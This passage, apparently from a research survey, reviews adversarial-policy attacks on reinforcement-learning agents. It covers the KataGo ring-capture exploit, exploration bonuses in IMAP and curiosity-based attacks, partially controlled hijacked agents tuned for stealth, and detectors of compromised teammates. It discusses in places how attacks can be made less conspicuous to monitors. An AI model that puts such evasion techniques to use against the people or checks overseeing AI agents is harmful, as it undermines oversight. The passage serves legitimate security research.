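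An earlier workshop version by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that agents also became more robust when trained against white-box adversaries. In the later version, which tested this on one simulated robot, it gave no clear improvement over training against ordinary adversaries.

### Searching with the victim's own network

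In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They can run the victim's network on any position and read its output, but they cannot see its weights. This gives them more access than an imitator has but less than a white-box attacker has. They call it gray-box access, and anyone who can install KataGo has it.

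Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network with a tree search. The network has a policy head, which assigns probabilities to the possible moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and the number of positions it adds per move is its number of visits. To add a position, it walks down the existing tree. At a position $x$ where the searching player is to move, it steps to the move $c$ with the highest

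$$\bar V(c) + k\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored below $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions explored so far, and $k$ is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high $\hat\pi(c)$ that the search has rarely explored. After the last visit, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

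Adversarial tree search samples the victim's moves directly from the victim's policy head. Ordinary self-play search instead uses the searching player's own network to find the opponent moves that are worst for that player. This works in self-play because the opponent is a copy of the player, but it is a mistake against a frozen victim, which may answer badly in ways the adversary's network wouldn't.

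Suppose the adversary can choose between a solid move that wins 30% of games and a trap. The trap always loses if the victim answers it correctly, but the victim's policy head selects the losing answer 90% of the time. Ordinary search concentrates on the correct answer, values the trap near 0 and plays the solid move. Adversarial search values the trap at 0.9 and plays it. In the terms used earlier, ordinary search is meant to find equilibrium play, while adversarial search is meant to find a best response.

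Timbers and colleagues had already put the victim's policy inside the search. In card games, they used that policy to infer from the victim's play which hidden cards it was likely to hold. In two small games where the exact best response can be computed, their method found between 86% and almost 100% of the victims' exploitability. It found only 69% for a hold'em player that calls every bet. According to Wang and colleagues, the method later won 90% of games against a version of AlphaZero without search and 65% against the same program with 800 visits.

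Sampling from the policy head models a victim that doesn't search, so it underestimates one that does. Wang and colleagues also tried a recursive version, which runs the victim's full search at each of its turns in the adversary's tree. This models the victim almost perfectly, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They suggest that a network trained to predict the moves the victim plays after searching would need less computation.

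### Curriculum, win rates and cost

The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers against 40, and starts from random weights. It trains only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the goal is to beat the victim, not copy it. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong victim and so learn nothing from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the victim's strength in stages. They also keep KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point on the board, so the network can learn even from lost games.

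KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so an adversary can train against early ones first. The first adversary trained against six networks in turn, all playing without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It moved to the next network whenever it won more than half of its games. It beat the strongest one in 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on.

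Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops the victim from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new one. Its curriculum had 28 stages, starting with eleven increasingly strong networks without search and then raising the final network's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. From the 2-visit stage on, the adversary had to win 75% of games to advance.

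This adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level beyond 128 visits, and the attack works well past that point:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Adversary's win rate | Games |
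|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | no | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | no | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | no | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures could be off by ten points or more, because 50 games is a small sample. The largest searches also used 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Still, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so few people could defend a program this way. The adversary uses only 600 visits, and more visits didn't help. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A later section covers how the attack fared against versions of KataGo trained to resist it.

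The passing adversary took 20.4 days to train on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The ring adversary took 2,223 days, or 14%, although it played less than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training. Most of that computing went to the victim's search in the late stages. An earlier version of the ring adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of games against the victim at 4,096 visits.

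### What each attack must see

Every attacker sees its own observations and knows whether it won. The baseline attack needs nothing more, as *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* also points out. The table lists what the other attacks need from the victim during training. The attack by Gong and colleagues uses an estimate of the victim's value function to guide exploration.

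| Attack | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Value function | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues (baseline) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | those it takes | no | no | no |
| Guo and colleagues | no | no | yes | estimated | no |
| Jiang and colleagues (ARCS) | yes | those it takes | yes | no | no |
| Bui and colleagues | yes | those it takes | yes | no | no |
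| Gong and colleagues | no | no | yes | estimated | no |
| Wang and colleagues | shared board | probabilities in any position | no | no | no |
| Casper and colleagues (full version) | shared images | probabilities in the current state | no | yes | yes |

More access has not always produced a stronger attack. Wu and colleagues gained nothing by replacing their copy of the victim with its true network. But their method uses the network only to predict an action and compute saliency, so the test is weak evidence about whether the activations would help an attacker. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies teams of cooperating agents and an attacker with too little information to train a copy. In several tasks, its attack, Misalign, matched or beat attacks that rely on a copy.

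The Go experiments suggest that an accurate model of the victim helps some adversaries more than others. The passing adversary had trained only against victims without search. Against a victim with 8 visits, it won 88% of games when its search modelled the victim's search exactly, but 15% when it sampled the victim's moves from the victim's policy head. The ring adversary had trained against searching victims, and the exact model gave it no advantage against victims with up to 128 visits. Its strategy probably works against so many replies that it doesn't need to predict them precisely.

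Access to the victim can save a lot of training, as the tenfold speed-up in football suggests, but an attacker may not need it to exploit a weakness that someone else has found. One member of Wang and colleagues' team, a strong Go player, studied the ring adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer assistance. The same player beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits. The trained adversary, whose search still predicted KataGo's replies, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero.

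## Exploring for weaknesses that random trial misses

Access to the victim can speed up an attacker's learning, but the adversary still has to find a winning behaviour by chance before PPO can improve it. In *IMAP*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) argue that adversaries trained only on wins and losses explore too little and settle for the first behaviour that works. Their attack, the intrinsically motivated adversarial policy, gives the adversary an extra reward for exploring.

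### How an attacker gets stuck

In the MuJoCo games, PPO draws new noise for each joint's torque at every step, so most of the noise cancels out over time. If a joint gets a one-unit push in a random direction at each of 100 steps, the pushes typically add up to about 10 units, compared with 100 if they all went in the same direction. The humanoid therefore wobbles around its current behavior and rarely tries something quite different, such as walking across the runner's path.

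When the reward arrives only at the end of a match, PPO can also settle on a weaker strategy before it tries a better one. The baseline attack collects 16,384 steps per batch, and a match of You Shall Not Pass lasts at most 500 steps, so a batch contains at least about 33 matches. Suppose that collapsing in a certain way wins 60% of matches and happens by chance in 5% of early ones, while a proper block wins 85% but happens in only one match in a thousand. If PPO raises the frequency of the collapse by a fifth at each update, the collapse takes over after about 17 updates, but on average the first block would not occur until about the 30th.

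When the attacker does happen to block, a win earns the same reward as a win by collapsing. It would need dozens of blocks to learn that blocking wins more often, and by then PPO has usually reduced the exploration noise that produced the first one. The same thing can happen with a real policy, which outputs torques rather than choosing between named tricks.

The clearest evidence that random trial misses weaknesses comes from a single-robot test. Zheng and colleagues attacked a walking robot, which earns a reward only for crossing a distant line, by making small changes to its input. SA-RL, which learns the changes with ordinary action noise, lowered the robot's average score only from 0.95 to 0.85 after 5 million steps. With one of the exploration bonuses described below, the attack lowered it to −0.04 in half a million steps.

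### Four reasons to try something new

IMAP keeps PPO and the signal for winning, and maximizes

$$J_{win}(\pi_\alpha) + \tau\, J_I(\pi_\alpha)$$

where $J_{win}$ is the adversary's win rate minus 1, since the adversary loses a point whenever the victim wins. $J_I$ is an exploration objective and $\tau$ is its weight. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time that matches spend in state $s$ under the adversary's current policy, with later steps counting less. The attacker chooses one of four objectives:

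- State coverage: $-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$. This is the entropy of $d$, which is 0 if the match stays in a single state and grows as time spreads over more states. Spending equal time in four states gives 1.39.
- Policy coverage: $-\sum_s \rho(s)\ln\rho(s)$, where $\rho$ adds up the distributions $d$ of all the adversary's policies so far. It rewards visits to states that no earlier version of the adversary has reached often.
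- Risk: $-\sum_s d(s)\,\|s_\nu - s^*\|$, where $s_\nu$ is the victim's part of the state and $s^*$ is a state that the attacker considers bad for the victim. The adversary earns more the closer the victim comes to $s^*$.
- Divergence: $\sum_s d(s)\, D_{KL}(\pi_\alpha \| \pi_m)$, where $\pi_m$ is a network that the attacker trains to imitate the average of the adversary's past policies. It rewards the adversary for acting differently from its earlier selves.

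Zheng and colleagues use the victim's starting state as the bad state $s^*$. This suits races, because a runner still near its starting position has not reached the finish line. It would suit sumo badly, because a wrestler starts on its feet and the bonus would reward the adversary for keeping it standing.

The divergence bonus is the only one that doesn't depend on the victim. If both policies add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a joint's torque, moving the average torque 0.1 away from the imitation's gives a divergence of 0.5 for that joint, whether or not the movement affects the victim. An adversary can therefore earn this bonus by moving in new but useless ways.

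### The adversary's states and the victim's

In a two-player game, the state includes both bodies, and the attacker can explore either. IMAP splits the two coverage objectives accordingly:

$$J_I = (1-\xi)\, J_I(\text{adversary's states}) + \xi\, J_I(\text{victim's states})$$

With $\xi = 0$ the adversary earns the bonus only for reaching new positions itself, and with $\xi = 1$ only for getting the victim into new positions. Zheng and colleagues expect that rewarding new victim positions will push the victim off the paths it learned in self-play. This resembles the action-deviation term of Wu and colleagues, but it applies to the victim's positions over a whole match instead of its next action, and it doesn't need a copy of the victim.

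IMAP also doesn't use the victim's actions, rewards or weights, which is why Zheng and colleagues call it black-box, but it does need the victim's state. They count 378 numbers in each humanoid's state in these games, whereas an opponent normally observes only 24 numbers about the other's body. An attacker without a local copy of the game would probably have to explore a cruder version of the victim's state.

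### Estimating how familiar a state is

A simulated humanoid never reaches exactly the same state twice, so the attacker can't count visits to each state. IMAP instead estimates the density around a state as 1 divided by the distance to its $K$-th nearest neighbour among the recorded states. The estimate is higher where the recorded states are closer together.

PPO needs a reward for each step, but entropy is a property of the whole state distribution. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the bonus at each step to the derivative of the objective with respect to $d(s)$, the time spent in state $s$. For entropy, this derivative is $-\ln d(s) - 1$, so with the distance estimate of $d(s)$, the bonus is the logarithm of the distance, up to a constant.

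Suppose the state is just the runner's position on the track, in metres, and $K$ is 2. In the latest batch the attacker recorded the positions 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Earlier batches also contained 1.9 and 2.1. The table gives the bonus without the constant.

| Runner's position | Distance in latest batch | Estimated density | State-coverage bonus | Distance in all batches | Policy-coverage bonus |
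|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | −2.3 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.56 | +0.6 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

State coverage rewards the adversary for letting the runner reach position 2.0 because that position is rare in the latest batch, so the adversary could keep returning to places it had already explored and abandoned. Policy coverage gives no such reward because it also counts where earlier adversaries have been.

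A standard density estimate would raise the distance to the power of the number of dimensions. Inside a logarithm, this only multiplies the bonus by a constant, which the weight $\tau$ can absorb. The memory needed for policy coverage is a bigger practical concern. Storing every state from the baseline attack's 20 million steps, at 756 numbers per state for the two humanoids, would take about 15 billion numbers, so an attacker would probably keep only a sample.

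### The bonus inside PPO

1. Choose one of the four bonuses and set $\tau$ to 1. Initialize the adversary's policy and two value functions, one for winning and one for the bonus.
2. Play a batch of matches against the frozen victim and add the states to the long-term store.
3. Compute the bonus for every step.
4. Estimate two advantages for each action, $\hat A_E$ from the wins and $\hat A_I$ from the bonuses.
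5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using $\hat A_E + \tau \hat A_I$ as the advantage.
6. Update both value functions, adjust $\tau$, and return to step 2.

Early in training the adversary loses nearly every match, so $\hat A_E$ is close to zero for every action and the bonus determines which actions PPO reinforces. Later the two advantages can conflict. If an action has $\hat A_E = -0.1$ and $\hat A_I = 0.4$, a bonus weight of 1 gives a combined advantage of 0.3, and PPO makes the action more likely even though it reduces the chance of winning. With a weight of 0.2 the sum is −0.02, and PPO makes the action slightly less likely. PPO's clipping still limits the update because both parts are summed into one advantage.

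### When the weight falls

An adversary that keeps chasing new states may never settle on the best attack. One remedy is a schedule such as $\tau_k = \beta(1-\rho)^k$, which shrinks the bonus at every update $k$, but the attacker has to search for good values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ in every game. Zheng and colleagues wanted a rule that adjusts itself. They require each new policy to win at least as often as the previous one, and attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to this requirement. The combined objective is then $(1+\lambda) J_{win} + J_I$ plus a constant, and dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives the original objective with

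$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,\big(J_{win}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{win}(\pi_k)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the weight reacts. The multiplier starts at 0 and must not become negative. The printed update leaves out this floor, but it is essential, because a 10-point gain in the first update at $\eta = 10$ would otherwise make $\lambda$ equal to −1 and $\tau$ infinite. With the floor, a run at $\eta = 10$ might go like this:

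| Update | Win rate | Change in points | $\lambda$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | +10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 15% | −5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 11% | −4 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 19% | +8 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 40% | +21 | 0 | 1 |

The weight falls only when the win rate falls. $\lambda$ is always $\eta$ times the gap between the adversary's best win rate so far and its current one. After update 3 the gap is 9 points, so $\lambda$ is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Every new best win rate resets the weight to 1, so an adversary that improves steadily keeps a weight of 1.

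Zheng and colleagues' rule cuts exploration when exploring seems to be reducing the adversary's wins. They describe it differently, saying that $\lambda$ grows as training progresses and the adversary moves from exploring to exploiting what it has found, but that describes the shrinking schedule they rejected.

Noise in the measured win rate could still lower the weight over time. With 33 matches per batch and a true win rate of 50%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 9 points. One lucky batch sets a record that later batches fail to match, and at $\eta = 10$ a win rate 15 points below the record gives a weight of 0.4. The bonus might therefore shrink during a long plateau for reasons unrelated to how much the adversary has explored.

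The step size also determines whether the rule has much effect. At $\eta = 1$, a 5-point drop in win rate lowers the weight only to 0.95, and even a fall from winning every match to winning none leaves it at 0.5. Zheng and colleagues tried step sizes of 1, 5, 10 and 50 and found that larger values did slightly better.

### Results against the runner and the kicker

In You Shall Not Pass, an adversary trained with the policy-coverage bonus and the weight rule won 83.91% of its matches, compared with 59.64% for a rerun of the baseline attack. However, the best of the five 2019 adversaries had already won 86% against the same runner, so the size of this gain depends on how weak one considers the baseline. In Kick and Defend, IMAP raised the win rate from 47.02% to 56.96%.

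In You Shall Not Pass, the attack kept its advantage when $\xi$ was 0.5 or 1, but its win rate fell to the baseline's 60% when $\xi$ was 0. According to Zheng and colleagues' formula, $\xi = 0$ rewards only coverage of the adversary's own states and $\xi = 1$ rewards only coverage of the victim's, so exploring the victim's states alone was enough. Unless their code swaps the two terms, the experiment supports the conclusion that covering the victim's states is critical, whereas they conclude that covering the adversary's own states is. The first conclusion is also more plausible, since the attacker is looking for weaknesses in the victim.

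They compared the four bonuses more fully on tasks where the attacker alters a single robot's inputs. The table gives the victim's average score on the nine tasks that reward it only for reaching a goal. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Victim's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| SA-RL, no bonus | 0.40 |
| State coverage | 0.34 |
| Policy coverage | 0.28 |
| Risk | 0.56 |
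| Divergence | 0.40 |

Policy coverage did best on average. The divergence bonus did no better than SA-RL, as one might expect, since it ignores the victim. The risk bonus was worst on average, though only it defeated the walking robot. Different bonuses found different weaknesses. One defended ant robot normally scored 5,359, and the risk bonus cut this to 2,611 while the other three left it above 3,100. Against a walker with the same defence, the risk bonus was the weakest of the four. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise testers to start with policy coverage and then try the rest.

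The weight rule has a mixed record in the same tasks. For an ant robot that has to cross a map of four rooms, it made the risk attack succeed, lowering the victim's score from 0.74 to 0.22. But it raised the walking robot's score from −0.04 to 0.80, undoing the strongest result of the risk bonus. It also weakened the policy-coverage attack on a humanoid that has to stand up, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.36. The average with the rule is 0.21, better than with any single bonus, but it uses a different bonus for each task, so it isn't comparable with the rows above.

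Zheng and colleagues report that the IMAP adversary in You Shall Not Pass learned a natural blocking skill, moving aggressively to stop the runner instead of lying down. The victim's states may become more varied when something gets in its way. As with ARCS, a blocker that wins 84% of matches by blocking may simply be a better player than the self-play blocker. Playing the IMAP adversary against a masked runner would show how much of its success comes from confusing the victim.

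### Curiosity about the victim's prospects

Gong and colleagues had added an exploration bonus to the value-difference attack a year earlier. They reasoned that a new state is worth exploring only if it is new in a way that matters to the victim.

They base their measure of what matters on a network that estimates the victim's value function. As in the value-difference attack, the attacker trains this network on the victim's rewards, here by reducing the same one-step prediction error that PPO computes. The network's last hidden layer turns each state $s$ into 256 numbers, written $\phi(s)$, which summarize what the network uses to predict how well the victim will do.

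The curiosity bonus comes from random network distillation, a standard exploration method that uses two small networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $\hat g$ trains to give the same outputs as the target on the states the adversary visits. Its error is the bonus:

$$e = \|\hat g(\phi(s)) - g(\phi(s))\|^2$$

The predictor has learned to match the target only on familiar inputs, so the bonus is larger on unfamiliar ones. If the target outputs (0.5, −0.2) and the predictor outputs (0.4, −0.1), the bonus is 0.02. If the predictor outputs (0.0, 0.4), the bonus is 0.61. This method doesn't need to store past states or search for neighbours. One drawback of combining it with $\phi$ is that a state the adversary has visited many times can look new again, because its 256 numbers change as the value network learns.

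Zheng and colleagues exclude this attack from their comparison, saying that it requires the victim's own value function. This is a misreading, because the attacker learns its own estimate of that function. The attack does need the victim's rewards, whereas IMAP does not.

The table compares the attack with Gong and colleagues' rerun of the value-difference attack and with a version that applies curiosity to the raw observations. The figures are average win rates in percent.

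| Game | Value difference | With curiosity about raw observations | With curiosity about the victim's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo Humans | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Sumo Ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Run to Goal Ants | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Both parts of the method help, but the gains are uneven. Using the victim's value instead of raw observations adds 4.8 points on average over the six games. Gong and colleagues report 5.8, the average over the five MuJoCo games. More than half of the total gain comes from Run to Goal Ants.

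They present that game as the first in which an adversarial policy works against an ant. But in their tests a normal opponent won 42% of matches against the victim, while the trained adversary won 27%, so an attacker could have done better by using the ordinary released agent. Still, training with curiosity produced wins that the value-difference attack almost never finds.

The weight on the curiosity bonus also favoured the new method. Gong and colleagues set it to 1 in You Shall Not Pass and Run to Goal Ants and to 0.5 elsewhere, but ran the value-difference attack with its designers' released settings. The weight stays fixed during training, and many small steps towards the wrong objective add up. Gong and colleagues argue that the bonus can do no harm because PPO changes the policy only a little at each update, but this does not prevent the steps from accumulating. IMAP's weight rule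 is meant to address this problem.

The masking test helps show whether exploration finds tricks or good play. In Kick and Defend, hiding the adversary from the victim raised the victim's non-loss rate from 16% to 90%, so the adversary had mostly been confusing it. In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the adversary let the runner recover to 99% against the value-difference adversary, but only from 18% to 40% against the curious one. Yet on video the curious adversary also lies on the ground in odd postures. Perhaps it has learned to lie where the runner will trip over it, which would work even if the runner couldn't see it.

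## Adversaries with partial control and less conspicuous behaviour

In You Shall Not Pass, the curious adversary still ends up on the ground in odd postures that anyone watching would notice. None of the attacks described so far gives the adversary a reason to look normal, and all of them let the attacker choose its agent's every action. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) relax both conditions by supposing that the attacker has hijacked an agent that already has a normal, or benign, policy and can control its actions only some of the time.

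### The attack budget

At each time step, the adversary's action comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ and from the benign policy otherwise. Liu and colleagues call $\epsilon_\pi$ the attack budget. Write $\hat\pi_\alpha$ for the benign policy, $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ for the attacker's, and $\pi_\alpha$ for the mixture that the victim actually faces. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha} V_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon_\pi)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon_\pi\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) \;\text{ in every state } s$$

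A budget of 0 allows no attack, while a budget of 1 removes the benign policy from the constraint and gives the attacker full control, as in all the earlier attacks.

The objective is to minimize the victim's value, whatever the adversary itself earns. Liu and colleagues call this the standard objective, but the baseline maximizes the adversary's own wins, and Guo and colleagues maximize the difference between the adversary's reward and the victim's. The three objectives are equivalent only in zero-sum games. When Guo and colleagues trained a StarCraft II adversary only to minimize the victim's reward, it almost never won because it never built an army. A partly controlled agent would probably be less affected, since its benign policy would still build the army most of the time.

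The attacker can still train with PPO, because the benign policy is as fixed as the victim's and can become part of the environment too:

1. Freeze both the victim and the benign policy.
2. At each step, let the attacker's policy propose an action.
3. Play the proposed action with probability $\epsilon_\pi$, and otherwise play an action from the benign policy.
4. Update the attacker's policy with PPO on the victim's reward, with the sign reversed.

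At a budget of 0.2, four out of five of the attacker's proposed actions have no effect. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the gradient for the attacker's policy includes a factor of $\epsilon_\pi$, so a smaller budget also weakens the learning signal.

The chance that the attacker controls five given steps in a row is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. A match of 500 steps contains 496 stretches of five steps, so the attacker fully controls about 0.16 of them on average. In most matches it never gets five consecutive steps. It therefore cannot use a contortion that the adversary must hold for a second or more.

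An attacker that controls only 20% of time steps can still push steadily. If the benign policy's torque at a joint averages zero and the attacker applies the maximum torque whenever it has control, the joint receives 20% of the maximum on average, and the body's inertia smooths out the switching between the two policies. However, the benign policy reacts to the resulting lean and corrects for it.

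A budget defined this way spreads the attacker's control evenly over the match. An attacker who could save its 20% for the right moments, such as the critical states in ARCS, would probably do more damage. Many real hijackings would also look different, since someone who steals a drone operator's password controls the drone completely until the operator notices. The coin flip fits better where a second controller keeps overriding the attacker's commands, or where an attacker with full control limits itself to look normal.

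### Three bounds and how little they promise

Liu and colleagues prove three results about how much an attacker with a given budget can change. All three use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the benign policy always goes left and the attacker always goes right, a budget of 0.2 produces a mixture that goes right 20% of the time, at a distance of 0.2 from the benign policy. This distance never exceeds the budget $\epsilon_\pi$.

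The table gives the bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, and their values at a discount of 0.99 and a budget of 0.2.

| What changes | Bound | Largest change possible | Bound at $\epsilon_\pi = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's value | $2\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 100 | 4,000 |
| The distribution of states (sum of absolute differences) | $2\gamma\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ | 2 | 39.6 |
| The next state, given the victim's action (total variation) | $\epsilon_\pi$ | 1 | 0.2 |

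The victim's value can never change by more than 100, so the value bound is uninformative once the budget exceeds 0.005, or one step in 200. The state bound is uninformative above a budget of about 0.01. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the value bound describes the worst case and may be loose when the discount is close to 1. Their argument that the states will look normal applies only when the budget is "sufficiently small", but their RoboSumo attacks use budgets of 0.2 and above, which is at least about 20 times too large for the state bound to be informative.

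A better proof would not fix this. Suppose the victim is a driver who earns 1 per step until an oncoming car swerves, and nothing afterwards. The benign oncoming driver never swerves, so the victim's value is 100. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker gets its first chance to swerve within five steps on average, and the victim's value falls to about 4. No game can be worse than this one, because play is always normal until the attacker's first action, and here the victim earns nothing after it. The true worst case at this budget is therefore a loss of about 96 out of 100. The harm a partly controlled agent does depends on how well the game lets the victim recover from the attacker's actions.

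The third bound is still informative at a budget of 0.2 because it covers only a single step. To the victim, the opponent is part of the environment's dynamics, and the bound limits how much those dynamics can change. Suppose that half of all matches involve an attack and an observer knows the normal dynamics exactly. After one transition, the observer can guess correctly at most 60% of the time. But evidence accumulates over a match. After 20 steps the attacker has acted at least once with probability 0.99, so the same reasoning no longer rules out near-certain detection, and the case for stealth has to rest on experiments.

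### Sumo with partial control

Liu and colleagues ran their attack in RoboSumo, which simulates wrestling matches between multi-legged robots. The matches were ant against ant, bug against bug and spider against spider. The robots observe the same kinds of features as the agents in the MuJoCo contests. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, the same as the baseline attack.

The main comparison was between an adversary with a budget of 0.2 and one with full control that won equally often. Plots compared the distributions of the victim's observations, using the features with the largest variance. These features stayed much closer to their values in a normal match when the victim faced the adversary with partial control.

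The comparison at equal win rates may not be fair, because the fully controlled adversary was probably far from its best. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues scored attackers against an undefended victim, counting a draw as half a win. The scores were 0.59 at a budget of 0.3, 0.78 at 0.7 and 0.90 at full control. Two equally strong wrestlers would each score 0.5, so if the benign opponent was about as strong as the victim, the attacker's gain over 0.5 was roughly proportional to its budget. An adversary with full control that wins no more than one with a budget of 0.2 may have come from early in training or from a poor run. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they found this adversary.

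The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of having less control. An attacker with full control can imitate any partly controlled one by flipping the coin itself, so it can always be at least as inconspicuous at the same win rate. The experiment instead compares an attacker that the constraint keeps close to normal behaviour with one that has no incentive to stay close. Liu and colleagues write that they use generative modelling to match the two distributions of states, but their objective contains no term for this, and only the budget limits the difference between the distributions.

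Liu and colleagues also measured the shift in the distribution of states at budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The partly controlled attacks caused a much smaller shift than full control did, and KL divergence and Hellinger distance showed the same pattern. At these budgets the less conspicuous attackers presumably also won less. The appendix plots win rates and non-loss rates for the two kinds of attack, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between stealth and winning.

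A distance between whole distributions can be small even when an adversary sometimes behaves very strangely. Suppose an opponent's torso is always at a height of 1.0 in normal matches. An adversary that always crouches at 0.4 produces a squared distance of 0.36. If it crouches only 20% of the time, the squared distance falls to 0.072, but each crouch looks just as odd, and someone who watched the whole match would still see it.

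One of the paper's tables gives weaker evidence that partial control makes attacks stealthier. For each pairing, it lists the ten features of the victim's observation that vary most against normal opponents and under each kind of attack. The lists for partly controlled attacks share 6 of the ten features with the lists for normal opponents for spiders, 9 for ants and 8 for bugs. The lists for fully controlled attacks share 6, 9 and 5. By this rough count, partial control made a difference only for the bugs.

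Liu and colleagues also published video clips at budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, in which matches at smaller budgets look more like normal play. They report no trained detector and no test of whether human viewers can tell the matches apart. So the evidence for stealth is a smaller shift in the victim's observations and their own judgment that the matches look similar.

### How a trained detector would see it

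Liu and colleagues argue that comparing actions is often impractical, because agents in a decentralized system may keep their actions private. An observer can often infer another agent's actions from its movements, however, and Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), built a detector on this idea. It watches for a team member that an attacker has taken over. Each agent trains a recurrent network to predict the probabilities of a teammate's next actions from its own observations. At every step it computes

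$$z_t = \ln \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action the teammate actually took. The score is 0 if the teammate did the most likely thing and negative otherwise. Dividing by the highest probability matters because an unlikely action is less suspicious when the network had no clear prediction. The detector averages the scores over a recent window and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

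Kazari and colleagues measure the detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked match as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Against an attacker that chose the compromised agent's actions, the detector scored 1 in two StarCraft II team battles, 0.980 in a game of tag and 0.979 in a food-gathering game. Attacks that altered only the agent's observations were somewhat harder to detect, and the lowest score against them was 0.873.

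These attackers had full control. A small example suggests how well the detector would work at a budget of 0.2. Suppose a benign agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the observer predicts these probabilities exactly. In normal play, the score averages −0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the attacker always picks the rarest action, the average falls to −1.79 under full control and to −0.67 at a budget of 0.2. The drop at a budget of 0.2 is only half a standard deviation, too small to detect from a single step, but after 36 steps the average lies three standard errors below normal. Partial control would therefore delay detection by a few dozen steps.

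For robots, whose actions are continuous, a detector can also use the size of the deviation. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict a Gaussian distribution over the other agent's action and score the observed action against it. If the prediction is right, the score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ in every state, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. For an agent with four torques, the mean is −2 and the variance is 2. The detector adds up deviations from this mean over time and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in all four test environments.

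An action far from the benign policy's mean lowers this score sharply. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the attacker chooses a torque 0.5 away from the mean, that one dimension contributes −12.5. The attack budget limits how often the agent misbehaves, but not how strange each action is.

Some work on attacks tests them against detectors. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures stealth by the size of the change to an agent's input and by the F1 score of a detector of abnormal actions. This score combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a lower score means a stealthier attack.

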